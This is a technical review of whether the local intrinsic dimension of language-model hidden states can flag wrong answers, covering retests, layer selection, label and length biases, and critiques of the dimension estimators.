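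The small loss is surprising if the score measures a local dimension. The closest neighbours of an answer to a trivia question should be answers to other trivia questions. Replacing all of these with answers about supplied passages changes the whole neighbourhood, so the estimate should describe a different region. The ranking of answers still holds, which suggests that it depends on a coarser property that different collections of answers share.

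### More neighbours, better detection

Yin and colleagues varied the neighbourhood size, k, and the number of reference answers. Detection improved as k grew and was best when k approached the size of the whole data set. With around 200 neighbours, LID was already about as good as the best entropy method.

If the score depended on a local dimension, detection should be best at some moderate k, where the estimate is no longer very noisy but the neighbourhood doesn't yet include distant, irrelevant answers.

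Less noise can explain some of the improvement from using more neighbours, but probably not the gain beyond k = 500. At k = 500, the sampling error is about 4.5% of the dimension. On TriviaQA, correct and incorrect answers differ by three dimensions and the AUROC is about 0.75. If LIDs are normally distributed within each group, these figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 30% of the dimension, so sampling error accounts for about 2% of the variance. Removing it entirely would raise the AUROC by only 0.002 or 0.003, so any larger gain must come from the extra neighbours themselves.

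### Position among all the answers

Consider what the MLE computes when k includes every other answer. With n other answers, the formula becomes

$$\hat d = \left[\log r_{\max} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\log r_j\right]^{-1}$$

where r_max is the distance to the farthest one. There is no neighbourhood left to select, because every answer is compared with practically the same cloud. The estimate is high when the average distance is close to the largest, which means that all the other answers are about equally far away. That is the usual situation of a point that lies outside a cloud.

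A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that four answers lie at distances of 4, 6, 8 and 10 from the centre of a cloud, in nearly perpendicular directions. Two new answers, A and B, lie at distances of 3 and 12 from the centre, each in a direction of its own. Pythagoras' theorem then gives the distances between them and the four:

| Distance of the other answer from the centre | Distance from A | Distance from B |
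|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.0 | 12.6 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 13.4 |
| 8 | 8.5 | 14.4 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 15.6 |
| Estimated dimension (MLE, k = 4) | 2.2 | 6.8 |

The estimate for B is three times as high as the estimate for A, although both estimates use the same four points. The difference comes entirely from how far A and B are from the centre.

Researchers had linked intrinsic dimension to outliers before anyone applied LID to language models. *Intrinsic Dimensional Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data* (von Brünken, Houle and Zimek, 2015) builds an outlier score on intrinsic dimension, and *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that outliers tend to have high LID. This suggests that the method flags an answer whose hidden state is unusual among the model's answers. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) explicitly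 takes this approach, adapting methods for recognising unusual inputs to the detection of wrong answers.

The position reading also explains why neighbours from another data set work nearly as well. An answer that is far from most trivia answers may also be far from answers about supplied passages, but its local surroundings in the two data sets have little in common.

Wrong answers are not always rare, which complicates this explanation. On HotpotQA, the 7B model was right only 26% of the time, and the AUROC was still 0.708. For wrong answers to be outliers there, they would have to be more scattered than the right ones, perhaps because there are many ways to be wrong, or because right answers are shorter and end in similar tokens.

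GeoMLE also did slightly better than the MLE in eleven of their twelve comparisons. This is the paper's best evidence for a local reading, because GeoMLE extrapolates to a radius of zero and so should be the more local estimator. However, the improvement averaged only about 0.01 for prompts without examples, and GeoMLE had to extrapolate a long way, from neighbourhoods of several hundred answers.

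Yin and colleagues plotted the answers with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a flat map. They saw vague clusters of right and wrong answers on CoQA and TydiQA but no clear ones on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The plots are inconclusive, because wrong answers could be scattered all around the right ones without forming a cluster.

A direct test would score each answer by its distance from the average hidden state, or by its average distance to all the other answers, and compare the AUROC with that of LID. If the simpler score did as well, there would be no reason to call the LID score a dimension. If LID still separated correct from incorrect answers at the same distance from the average hidden state, it would be measuring something about the hidden states around each answer.

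The score can still be useful if it works for a reason other than the intended one, but the reason determines when it will fail. A score that measures local complexity should keep working when the questions change, whereas one that measures how unusual an answer is should flag correct answers in unusual formats and miss errors that the model makes repeatedly.

### The effect of instruction tuning

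A cut-off that works for one version of a model may not work for the next. Yin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to follow instructions on 756 tasks with 200 examples each. They saved the model every 300 steps up to step 3,000 and measured each saved version's accuracy and total LID on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and TydiQA.

Accuracy and average LID both tended to rise during training, so versions of the model with a higher average LID tended to be more accurate. Within one version, however, a higher LID suggests a wrong answer. A cut-off set before training would therefore flag more answers after training, even though the model makes fewer mistakes.

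Yin and colleagues attribute the rise to richer representations, as the model learns to handle more varied tasks. They also report that accuracy and LID dipped together at steps 600 and 1,800 on TriviaQA and at step 1,800 on TydiQA, and they suggest using LID to choose which saved version of the model to keep. Dips at two steps are weak support for that, since the comparison covers only ten versions from one training run. The LID estimates also used 500 neighbours out of 1,000 answers, which is half of the whole set.

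### Correctness and honesty

The paper's title refers to truthfulness, but its experiments measure whether an answer matches a reference. Honesty is different because it depends on whether speakers say what they believe, so an honest answer can be wrong and a lie can happen to be correct.

When Llama-2 answered "Jeeves" to the question about Barrie's butler, it probably made a mistake, since Jeeves is a famous manservant from other stories. The same answer would be dishonest if the model represented Crichton as correct and said "Jeeves" anyway. The published experiments include no cases designed to produce this kind of dishonesty, so they don't show whether LID would be high for a deliberate falsehood.

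There are reasons to doubt that it would. A model that makes something up is often uncertain, and this uncertainty may scatter its answers. A model following an instruction to lie can choose a false answer confidently and write it in the same form as a true one. On the other hand, instructions to lie are unusual prompts, which might move the hidden states of all the model's answers, both true and false.

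An experiment could start with questions that a model reliably answers correctly. It would ask the model for a true answer to some and a convincing false answer to others, using prompts of similar length and wording. It would also need a third group, in which the model follows an equally unusual instruction but still answers truthfully. A higher LID for the false answers than for both truthful groups would be evidence that the score responds to dishonesty as well as to error.

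## Retests of the correctness score

Two years after Yin and colleagues reported average AUROCs of about 0.75 for LID, Wang and colleagues found it only slightly better than guessing in a larger test on newer models. They included LID as a baseline in a study of which layer of a model best reveals wrong answers. Over five sets of questions, its average AUROC was 0.530 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.558 for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

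### The 2026 results

Each model answered between 7,405 and 10,000 test questions per dataset. SQuAD and PsiLoQA, like CoQA, supply a passage that contains the answer. Answers that matched the reference exactly counted as correct, and a judging model graded the rest.

Three of the five sets also appeared in the 2024 paper:

| Questions | 2024: Llama-2-7B, GeoMLE | 2024: Llama-2-13B, MLE | 2026: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2026: Mistral-7B-Instruct |
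|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.506 | 0.527 |
| HotpotQA | 0.708 | 0.747 | 0.517 | 0.552 |
| TriviaQA | 0.771 | 0.748 | 0.499 | 0.497 |
| SQuAD | – | – | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| PsiLoQA | – | – | 0.599 | 0.645 |

With this many answers, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.006, so chance can't explain gaps of 0.16 to 0.27.

Other methods also did badly on Llama. Semantic entropy, the strongest alternative to LID in 2024, averaged 0.531, and on PsiLoQA predictive entropy scored 0.360, below LID's 0.599. But on Mistral, semantic entropy averaged 0.656, well ahead of LID.

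### Differences between the two tests

Several parts of the set-up changed at once, and Wang and colleagues examined only some of them separately:

| | 2024 | 2026 | Effect on LID examined separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-2-7B and 13B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct | No, Llama-2 was not rerun |
| Labels | ROUGE-L of at least 0.5 | Exact match, then a judging model | No |
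| Answer length and stopping | Published examples are short and end with the answer | Up to 30 tokens, and Llama often continues to the limit | Yes, by cutting answers at the first sentence |
| Layer | After the maximum of a single-peaked profile | After the maximum, in models whose profile often has two peaks | Partly, by comparison with the best layer |
| Neighbours | 500 out of 2,000 answers | Not stated | No |

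The labels probably don't explain the whole difference, because the 2024 AUROCs stayed at 0.735 or above with two alternative kinds of label.

The neighbourhood size could matter more. If the 2026 test used 20 neighbours, each estimate would have a standard error of 24%. Adding that noise to the 2024 spread of LIDs on TriviaQA would lower an AUROC of 0.75 to about 0.70, which is still far from 0.50. But this calculation assumes that changing the number of neighbours only changes the noise. If the 2024 score really measured how far an answer was from all the others, a small neighbourhood could also remove the signal.

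Wang and colleagues thank Fan Yin, first author of the 2024 paper, for discussions, so they are less likely to have simply misunderstood the method. A decisive retest would start from the original Llama-2 answers, reproduce the original scores, and then change the labels, the neighbourhood and the model one at a time.

### Two peaks of dimension

The 2024 rule, which picks the layer after the one with the highest dimension, works if dimension rises to a single peak in the middle of the network. In the newer models, Wang and colleagues often found two peaks, one in the middle layers and another, usually higher, near the output. On HotpotQA, TriviaQA and PsiLoQA, dimension was often highest in a very late layer, so a rule based on the maximum often skips the middle layers.

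They suggest that the first peak reflects abstract meaning, while the late one reflects details of wording that the model needs to predict the next token. Their alternative rule is to use the first effective peak of intrinsic dimension, or FEPoID. They estimate the dimension of the answers' last tokens at each layer with TwoNN, then check the peaks in order from the first layer. They reject a peak if the dimension rises at every step across the few layers after it and ends above the peak's value.

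For example, suppose the dimensions at twelve layers are 8, 10, 9, 11, 13, 15, 12, 11, 13, 16, 19 and 14. The maximum is at layer 11, so the 2024 rule would use layer 12, the last one. If FEPoID checks the next three layers after each peak, it rejects the peak of 10 at layer 2 because two of the next three values, 11 and 13, are higher. It accepts the peak of 15 at layer 6 because the next three values, 12, 11 and 13, are all lower. For the 8-billion-parameter models, Wang and colleagues checked the next seven layers.

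Not every study finds a high late peak. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* reports a single rise and fall in intrinsic dimension across 28 models answering multiple-choice questions. The pattern was clearest in the update each layer adds to the hidden state, and more gradual in the hidden state itself. In the models Cheng and colleagues studied, the late peak was usually smaller than the earlier one. The maximum can therefore be in the middle layers or near the end, depending on the model, the text and the vectors measured.

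LID's low score is partly due to a badly chosen layer. Wang and colleagues report a relatively large gap between LID's AUROC at the chosen layer and at its best layer, though finding the best layer this way requires labelled answers. They used FEPoID to choose layers for a trained classifier but did not report LID scores at those layers.

Two comparisons suggest that the choice of layer doesn't fully explain LID's poor results. A classifier trained at the layer of maximum dimension had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.79 on HotpotQA and TriviaQA, so those layers contain information about correctness that LID doesn't capture. On CoQA with Llama, the classifier's AUROC was 0.671 both at the maximum and at the layer chosen by FEPoID, so the two rules almost certainly chose the same layer, yet LID scored only 0.506. This comparison is approximate because the LID method uses the layer after the maximum and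 its own estimates of dimension.

### Answers cut at the first sentence

When Llama continues after answering, its last token may have little to do with the answer. For example, when asked which corner of Missouri a radio station is in, Llama named the Ozark Mountains and repeated the name until it reached the 30-token limit mid-sentence. Mistral usually stopped soon after its first sentence.

Wang and colleagues therefore cut each answer at its first full stop, skipping those in abbreviations, initials and decimal numbers, and took the hidden state there. The LID scores changed as follows:

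| Questions | Llama: whole answer | Llama: first sentence | Mistral: whole answer | Mistral: first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.506 | 0.554 | 0.527 | 0.529 |
| SQuAD | 0.528 | 0.573 | 0.569 | 0.578 |
| HotpotQA | 0.517 | 0.571 | 0.552 | 0.559 |
| TriviaQA | 0.499 | 0.555 | 0.497 | 0.490 |
| PsiLoQA | 0.599 | 0.665 | 0.645 | 0.660 |
| Average | 0.530 | 0.584 | 0.558 | 0.563 |

Text after the answer clearly made LID a worse predictor of correctness on Llama, but removing that text closed only a quarter of the gap to the 2024 level. Removing it made almost no difference on Mistral.

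Other methods improved much more. On Llama, the average for semantic entropy rose from 0.531 to 0.749. EigenScore, which measures how widely the hidden states of several sampled answers to one question spread out, rose from 0.550 to 0.776. Errors in the cut Llama answers could therefore be detected, but LID still detected them poorly.

Cutting an answer short can also change whether it is right. Asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, Llama began with "No." and then wrote that both were American, so the answer was yes. Labels for whole answers can't safely be reused for the cut ones, because here the first sentence is wrong but the full text ends with the right answer.

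### Dimension for the layer, a classifier for the answer

Wang and colleagues propose using intrinsic dimension to choose the layer and a small neural network to detect wrong answers. For each set of questions, they trained the network on the hidden states of 9,000 labelled answers and used another 1,000 for validation. The average AUROC was 0.725 for Llama and 0.853 for Mistral with whole answers, and 0.875 and 0.869 with first sentences.

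Dimension itself contributes little to these scores. The network did almost as well when the researchers chose the layer by its error on the validation answers instead:

| How the layer was chosen | Llama: whole answers | Mistral: whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| First effective peak | 0.725 | 0.853 |
| Lowest validation error | 0.725 | 0.846 |
| Highest dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 |

The main benefit of FEPoID is convenience. It chooses a layer without labels and took about 10 seconds for all 32 layers, compared with 30 seconds for training and validating a network at each layer. The classifier still needs labels to train.

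These results don't show that LID works as a correctness score. The dimension used to choose a layer is a single number for the whole set of answers, so it can't rank individual answers. Cutting the answers short also barely changed the dimension at the chosen layers, even though it made right and wrong answers easier to separate. On TriviaQA, a measure comparing the variance between the two groups with the variance within them rose from 0.0013 to 0.0185.

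A classifier can succeed where LID fails because it uses directions, while LID uses only distances. Suppose the right answers all lie on one side of a plane, and the wrong answers are their mirror image on the other side. A classifier can separate them perfectly by checking which side an answer is on. But reflection preserves every distance, so each wrong answer has the same LID as its mirror image and the AUROC is 0.5.

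*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) gives evidence for such a difference in position. It finds that in eleven models, information about correctness occupies only two to eight directions of a space with at least 768 dimensions. Errors can be detected just by comparing an answer's representation with the average representations of right and wrong answers. A shift in so few directions can have little effect on distances. If two answers are 10 apart and one moves by 3 at right angles to the line between them, the distance grows only to 10.4.

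### Labels and answer length

*The Illusion of Progress* shows how much a change of labels can lower the scores of related methods, of which effective rank is the closest to LID. These are the average AUROCs over three sets of questions, without examples in the prompt:

| Method | Llama: ROUGE-L labels | Llama: judging model | Mistral: ROUGE-L labels | Mistral: judging model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
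| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |

The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop in perplexity's AUROC, from 0.852 to 0.584, on one set of Mistral answers. That percentage is the difference divided by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%.

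Answer length explains part of the pattern. Effective rank correlated with answer length at 0.76 on Llama and 0.80 on Mistral, and EigenScore at 0.83 and 0.89. With five examples in the prompt and labels from the judging model, answer length in tokens had an average AUROC of 0.671 on Llama and 0.693 on Mistral, only slightly below effective rank's 0.678 and 0.697. In another test, the researchers duplicated the sentences in Mistral's answers. With four duplicates, the AUROC on one set of questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964, although the answers contained no new information.

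If LID's score fell as much as effective rank's did when the labels changed, its 2024 average of 0.746 for Llama-2-7B would drop to about 0.59 to 0.62, close to the 0.584 that Wang and colleagues found for Llama's first sentences. The alternative labels used in 2024 caused no such drop, but both they and the main 2024 labels could still penalise long answers. LID's correlation with answer length in the original experiments would help to show whether such a bias raised its scores.

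### Kinds of fault

A wrong answer may also be off-topic, contradictory or incomplete, and a detector may respond to one of these faults instead of the error. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, separated the faults for three measures other than LID:

- The hidden score is the logarithm of the volume spanned by a text's hidden states, divided by the number of tokens.
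- Matrix entropy measures how evenly those hidden states spread over straight directions.
- The attention score measures how strongly each token attends to itself.

They wrote questions with numerical answers about multiplication, the dates of historical events and the number of times a word occurs in a list. They then inserted each fault into a fixed response and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read the result. With all three subjects mixed, the AUROCs were:

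| Fault | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number (largest error) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Hesitant wording | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Answer to another question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Contradictory answers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Answer cut short | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

All three measures were much better at detecting irrelevance than wrong numbers. An AUROC of 0.03 means that the hidden score almost always rated the contradictory texts as more trustworthy than the correct ones. Yeats and colleagues created these contradictions by repeating the response with different numbers, which also made the texts longer and more repetitive. The measures may have responded to the repetition instead of the contradiction. Each figure is also the best over all layers, so it overstates what a user could expect without labels for choosing a layer.

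LID could have similar biases. Its low scores on Llama's whole answers show that it is sensitive to how a text ends, and the 2024 reference answers stood out because their LID fell at the last token. Measuring LID on answers with the same controlled faults would show whether an incomplete answer raises it more than a false one.

### Changes of subject

The same experiment shows how misleading an AUROC from a single subject can be. For the largest numerical errors, the results were:

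| Subject | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Historical dates | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Word counts | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| All three mixed | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The drop in the mixed set is partly due to typical scores differing between subjects. Suppose that right answers score 5 and 6 in multiplication and 9 and 10 in history, while wrong ones score 7 and 8 in multiplication and 11 and 12 in history. The AUROC is 1 within each subject but 0.75 in the mixed set, because the right history answers score higher than the wrong multiplication answers.

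Yeats and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each response with six copies, with the number changed by 1, 2 or 5 in either direction. They subtracted the copies' average score from the response's score and divided the result by the standard deviation of the copies' scores. For the smallest errors in the mixed set, this raised the AUROC to 0.96 for the hidden score and matrix entropy, and to 0.89 for the attention score. The correction works well for numbers, but it requires finding the answer in the text and making up suitable alternatives, which is harder when the answer is a name or an explanation.

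Yin and colleagues took neighbours from other data sets with little loss, but they ranked the answers within one data set at a time, so their result doesn't show that a single LID cut-off would work for both trivia and reading questions.

Questions within one subject also differ in difficulty. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, sampled ten answers to each question and also computed an AUROC that compares right and wrong answers only within the same question. A detector that only recognises hard questions scores 0.5 on this measure. Their trained detector scored between 0.81 and 0.88. Applying the same test to LID would show whether it depends on the answer or only on the question.

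### Later benchmarks and related measures

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on 17 data sets, but not LID. It does include EigenScore, which also summarises the geometry of hidden states without using labels. EigenScore doesn't estimate local dimension, but its results show how another geometric score compares with trained classifiers.

The next table gives average AUROCs on question answering. The trained classifier is the one at the FEPoID layer for Wang and colleagues, SAPLMA for Li and colleagues, and their own detector for Sharma and colleagues.

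| Source | Model | EigenScore | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.550 | 0.725 |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.714 | 0.853 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.620 | 0.810 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.645 | 0.760 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 0.594 | 0.809 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 0.598 | 0.740 |
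| Sharma and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.632 | 0.867 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.596 | 0.854 |

The trained classifier scores highest in every row. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) also finds that EigenScore performs at chance on one set of questions across three model families. SAPLMA, a trained classifier, averaged only about 0.61 in the 2024 comparison, well below LID. The later results suggest that this was low for a trained classifier, perhaps because of the layer or the 3,000 answers used for training.

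Sharma and colleagues also tested whether wrong answers, as a group, spread over more directions than right ones. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the effective rank of wrong answers was 2.0 to 2.2 times that of an equal number of right ones. When they controlled for the question by pairing one right and one wrong answer to each, the ratio was still 1.5 to 1.6. This supports the original observation that wrong answers are more varied.

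But a difference between groups doesn't provide a good score for single answers. The ratio was largest at the embedding layer, where a trained classifier had an AUROC of 0.765. The ratio was smaller in the middle layers, but the classifier's AUROC averaged 0.868 there.

Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, had more success with a related measure, which counts the straight directions in a text's hidden states that are nearly as strong as the strongest one. They report that it outperformed the other detectors they tried on two data sets and three models. They choose the layer, the threshold for counting a direction and the final cut-off on validation data, so the method needs labels. The count also can't exceed the number of tokens in the text, which could favour long texts.

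One of those data sets is RAGTruth, which contains answers based on retrieved documents. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 other methods on it and found AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57, whether or not the method used labels. On HaluBench, another set of freely generated answers, the label-free methods were again near chance, but SAPLMA and a second trained classifier reached about 0.91.

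Four of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's six data sets put both the right and the wrong answer in the prompt. On one of these, a simple comparison of the wording had an AUROC of 0.98 without using the model's hidden states, so high scores elsewhere also need checking. Running D-Score and LID on the same RAGTruth answers, with length as a baseline, would show whether D-Score's success depends on the data, the tuning or the measure itself.

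## What the estimators measure in practice

Schulte and Rügamer argue that for the layers of a neural network, the output of the MLE, TwoNN and GRIDE isn't even a biased estimate of dimension, because its rise and fall from layer to layer doesn't follow the true dimension.

### The Lipschitz argument

A map is Lipschitz if it never increases the distance between two points by more than some fixed factor L. Doubling every length is Lipschitz with L = 2. The square root is not Lipschitz, because the factor by which it separates points grows without limit near zero. For example, it maps 0 and 0.0001 to 0 and 0.01, which are 100 times as far apart.

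The argument has four steps:

1. Almost every component of a network is Lipschitz, including linear layers, the usual activation functions, softmax, normalisation and the addition of a layer's output to its input. A chain of Lipschitz maps is also Lipschitz.
2. A Lipschitz map can't raise the pointwise dimension.
3. The true dimension can therefore stay level or fall from one layer to the next, but it can't rise.
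4. Estimates rise in the early layers of almost every network that researchers have measured. They can't be following the true dimension, even with a constant bias.

Standard attention has no single L that works for all inputs, but it has one when the inputs are bounded, which is enough for the argument.

To prove the second step, take a small ball of radius ρ around a point x, and let y be the point to which the map sends x. Every point of the ball lands within Lρ of y. If μ is the distribution before the map and ν the distribution after it, then

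$$\nu(B(y, L\rho)) \ge \mu(B(x,\rho))$$

Take logarithms and divide by log(Lρ), which is negative for a small radius and so reverses the inequality:

$$\frac{\log \nu(B(y,L\rho))}{\log (L\rho)} \le \frac{\log \mu(B(x,\rho))}{\log\rho + \log L}$$

As ρ shrinks to zero, the log L term becomes negligible. The left side approaches the dimension at y and the right side approaches the dimension at x, so the dimension at y is at most the dimension at x.

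The proof concerns one point at a time, so it also covers data that lie on several separate manifolds. Schulte and Rügamer estimated the dimension in the image network ResNet-34 for one category of photographs at a time, and the estimates still rose.

The argument has a gap for language models. A layer of an image network computes its output from the same vector whose dimension the researcher estimates, but a transformer layer computes the last token's new state from the states of all earlier tokens as well as its own. Suppose every text ends with the same full stop and one earlier token varies along a line. The last token's state starts as a single point, with dimension 0. After attention mixes in the earlier token, the state varies along a curve, with dimension 1. The theorem limits the dimension of all the hidden states of a text taken together, so it doesn't rule out this rise at the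 last token.

### Countably many texts

A separate argument applies only to language models. A vocabulary is finite, so there are finitely many possible texts of each length and countably many in total. Each text produces fixed hidden states, so the attainable hidden states at any layer are countable too. Any state that occurs has some positive probability c, and a ball around it contains at least that much probability however small its radius r. The ratio log c / log r goes to zero as r does, so the pointwise dimension is zero at every layer.

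Schulte and Rügamer don't extend this argument to images, because we naturally think of one image changing smoothly into another, whereas there are no intermediate steps between two words.

This closes the gap left by attention, since an estimate of 10 or 40 is not zero. But the result would be the same for any model and any collection of texts, and even for points spread along a line if a computer rounded their positions to six decimal places. Those points have dimension zero, yet they fill the line for every practical purpose, so an estimate of 1 would be the useful answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^94 possible texts of 20 tokens, so no sample is nearly dense enough to show the gaps between them.

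### Underestimation and growing distances

Schulte and Rügamer also tested the estimators on 5,000 points spread evenly through balls of known dimension. TwoNN and the MLE both underestimated the dimension, and the shortfall grew with the true dimension. The length of the vectors made little difference. In a similar check by Quemy, TwoNN returned 5, 14, 28 and 45 for true dimensions of 5, 15, 40 and 80.

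A bias like this distorts the size of the differences between estimates but keeps their order. It doesn't explain why the estimates change from layer to layer, so Schulte and Rügamer examined the neighbour distances directly, using the last tokens of their Wikipedia passages in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In the early layers, the distances to the 1st and 2nd neighbours grew by about the same amount as those to the 32nd and 64th. Adding the same amount to each distance raises the estimate, as in the worked example for the MLE. In later layers, the distances to the farther neighbours grew slightly faster, and the estimates fell a little.

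The vectors also grew longer, in much the same pattern as the neighbour distances. Schulte and Rügamer think this growth probably caused the increase in distances and, through it, the estimates. They rule out the number of components in each vector, which stays at 4,096, and the average angle between vectors, which changes little.

But longer vectors can't be the whole cause, because doubling the length of every vector leaves the estimate unchanged. In the convolutional image networks that Schulte and Rügamer tested, the vectors tended to get shorter across the layers while the estimates showed the usual early rise. (The number of components in each vector also fell in those networks.)

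We would also expect distances to grow together if the data spread into new directions. Suppose a token has neighbours at distances 1.0 and 1.2, and a layer then gives each hidden state its own new component, perpendicular to the old directions, so that the new components of any two states are 3 units apart. By Pythagoras' theorem, the distances become 3.16 and 3.23. Their ratio falls from 1.20 to 1.02, and the estimate from this one ratio rises from 5.5 to about 46. The arithmetic of the distances therefore explains how the estimate rises, but it doesn't show that the number of directions stayed the same.

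### The entropy of the eigenvalue spectrum

Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates reflect how evenly the variance of the hidden states spreads over straight directions. To measure this, they subtract the average vector and find the principal components of the cloud. Each component has an eigenvalue, which is proportional to the variance in that direction. Dividing each eigenvalue by their total gives the shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and the spectral entropy is

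$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The exponential of S is the number of equally strong directions that would give the same entropy. With four directions, it behaves like this:

| Shares of the variance | Spectral entropy in nats | Equivalent number of directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.94 | 2.6 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.2 |

Spectral entropy uses the same formula as contextual entropy, but applies it to shares of variance across a whole cloud of hidden states rather than to the probabilities of possible next tokens at one position. If a model were certain of the next token at every position and the tokens were all different, contextual entropy would be zero everywhere, but the hidden states could still spread over many directions.

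Spectral entropy rose strongly in the early layers of all three language models and fell later, much as the GRIDE estimates did. The two measures also had similar profiles in image networks. Spectral entropy needs no assumption about manifolds, and no theorem prevents it from rising between layers, so it avoids the contradiction.

The evidence for the connection is a visual match between curves, most of which rise once and then fall. Many quantities could follow such a curve, and the match doesn't show that one causes the other. Mathematically, intrinsic dimension and spectral entropy can differ by any amount. For example, the point (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, ..., cos 10t, sin 10t) traces a closed curve in 20 dimensions as t runs from 0 to 2π. Its variance is equal in all 20 directions, so its spectral entropy is log 20, or 3.0 nats. But the curve has dimension 1, and a dense enough sample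 would give that estimate.

Nearest-neighbour dimension and linear spread can also differ in real models. Lee and colleagues compared Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The TwoNN estimate for last-token representations stayed around ten, while the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance grew in proportion to the model's hidden size. The number of components also had a rank correlation of at least 0.86 with the data set's compressed file size in seven of nine models. For TwoNN, the correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.05.

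These results show that the nearest-neighbour estimates aren't just a count of straight directions. The results don't refute Schulte and Rügamer, because a 99% cut-off depends heavily on directions with very little variance, which hardly affect spectral entropy. A better test would be to compute spectral entropy on the ordered and shuffled sentences that Lee and colleagues used. If spectral entropy rose with shuffling while TwoNN fell, TwoNN couldn't be measuring spectral entropy.

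### A thin strip at a fixed scale

The Lipschitz theorem concerns balls whose radius shrinks to zero. The estimators use the distances between actual points, which don't.

A strip 1,000 units long and 0.1 wide has dimension 2. If 1,000 points are spread evenly over it, a typical point has about 10 others within distance 5 and 20 within distance 10, so the two-count formula gives log 2 / log 2 = 1. The estimate is 1 because these distances are much larger than the strip's width, so the neighbours are arranged almost as if they were on a line.

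Stretching the strip across its width by a factor of 1,000 gives a rectangle 1,000 units long and 100 wide. A point near the middle now has on average 12.6 others within distance 20 and 50.3 within distance 40, so the formula gives log 4 / log 2 = 2. This is double the estimate for the original strip, although the map is Lipschitz with L = 1,000 and the true dimension is 2 both before and after stretching.

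The inequality in the proof still holds, but it only requires a ball of radius 10,000 in the rectangle to contain at least as many points as a ball of radius 10 did in the strip. This is always true because a ball of radius 10,000 contains the entire rectangle. The inequality constrains the dimension only at radii so small that log L is negligible compared with log ρ, and no practical sample has neighbours that close.

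Under this reply, the estimates still describe the data at a particular scale. They indicate the number of directions in which the points extend farther than the distances to their neighbours. A rise between layers can then mean that the network has amplified differences that were previously too small to affect those distances. At the last token of a text, it can also mean that attention has brought in differences from other positions. Osman and colleagues also found regimes that fit this reading when they varied the neighbourhood size, since the same cloud of points gave different dimensions at different scales.

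It doesn't justify the claim that the estimate is the dimension of a manifold or a count of the variables the model uses. It also makes comparisons between layers harder to interpret, because even with the same k at every layer, the distance to the k-th neighbour changes, and so does the size of the differences the estimate can detect.

Schulte and Rügamer propose that a reliable estimator's values should at least not rise across the layers of a Lipschitz network. This requirement is right for an estimate of the true dimension, but a method that correctly describes the visible scale would fail it. The MLE with k = 20 would need about 250,000 points to give 2 for the original strip, because the 20th neighbour lies within half the strip's width only with that many points.

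The strip example shows that finite scale could explain the rise, but not whether it does in an actual network. Adding points to the cloud could test this. If thin directions are hidden in the early layers, the extra points should raise the early estimates more than the later ones, shrinking the rise between layers.

### Token embeddings at two radii

*Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, by Robinson, Dey and Chiang, measures how the dimension around a token changes with scale. For each token in a model's vocabulary, the method counts the other embeddings within a growing radius and plots the log of the count against the log of the radius. The slope is the local dimension. On a gently curved manifold, the slope should stay constant at small enough radii.

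The paper also tests a weaker assumption, that the slope may fall as the radius grows but not rise. This allows shapes like the strip, where the slope is 2 at radii below the width and 1 at radii above it. A rising slope suggests something irregular, such as a thread that runs into a solid ball.

| Model | Tokens tested | Tokens that fail the manifold test | Median dimension, small radius | Median dimension, larger radius |
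|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

Far fewer tokens fail the weaker test: 19 in GPT-2, three in Mistral, one in Llemma and none in Pythia.

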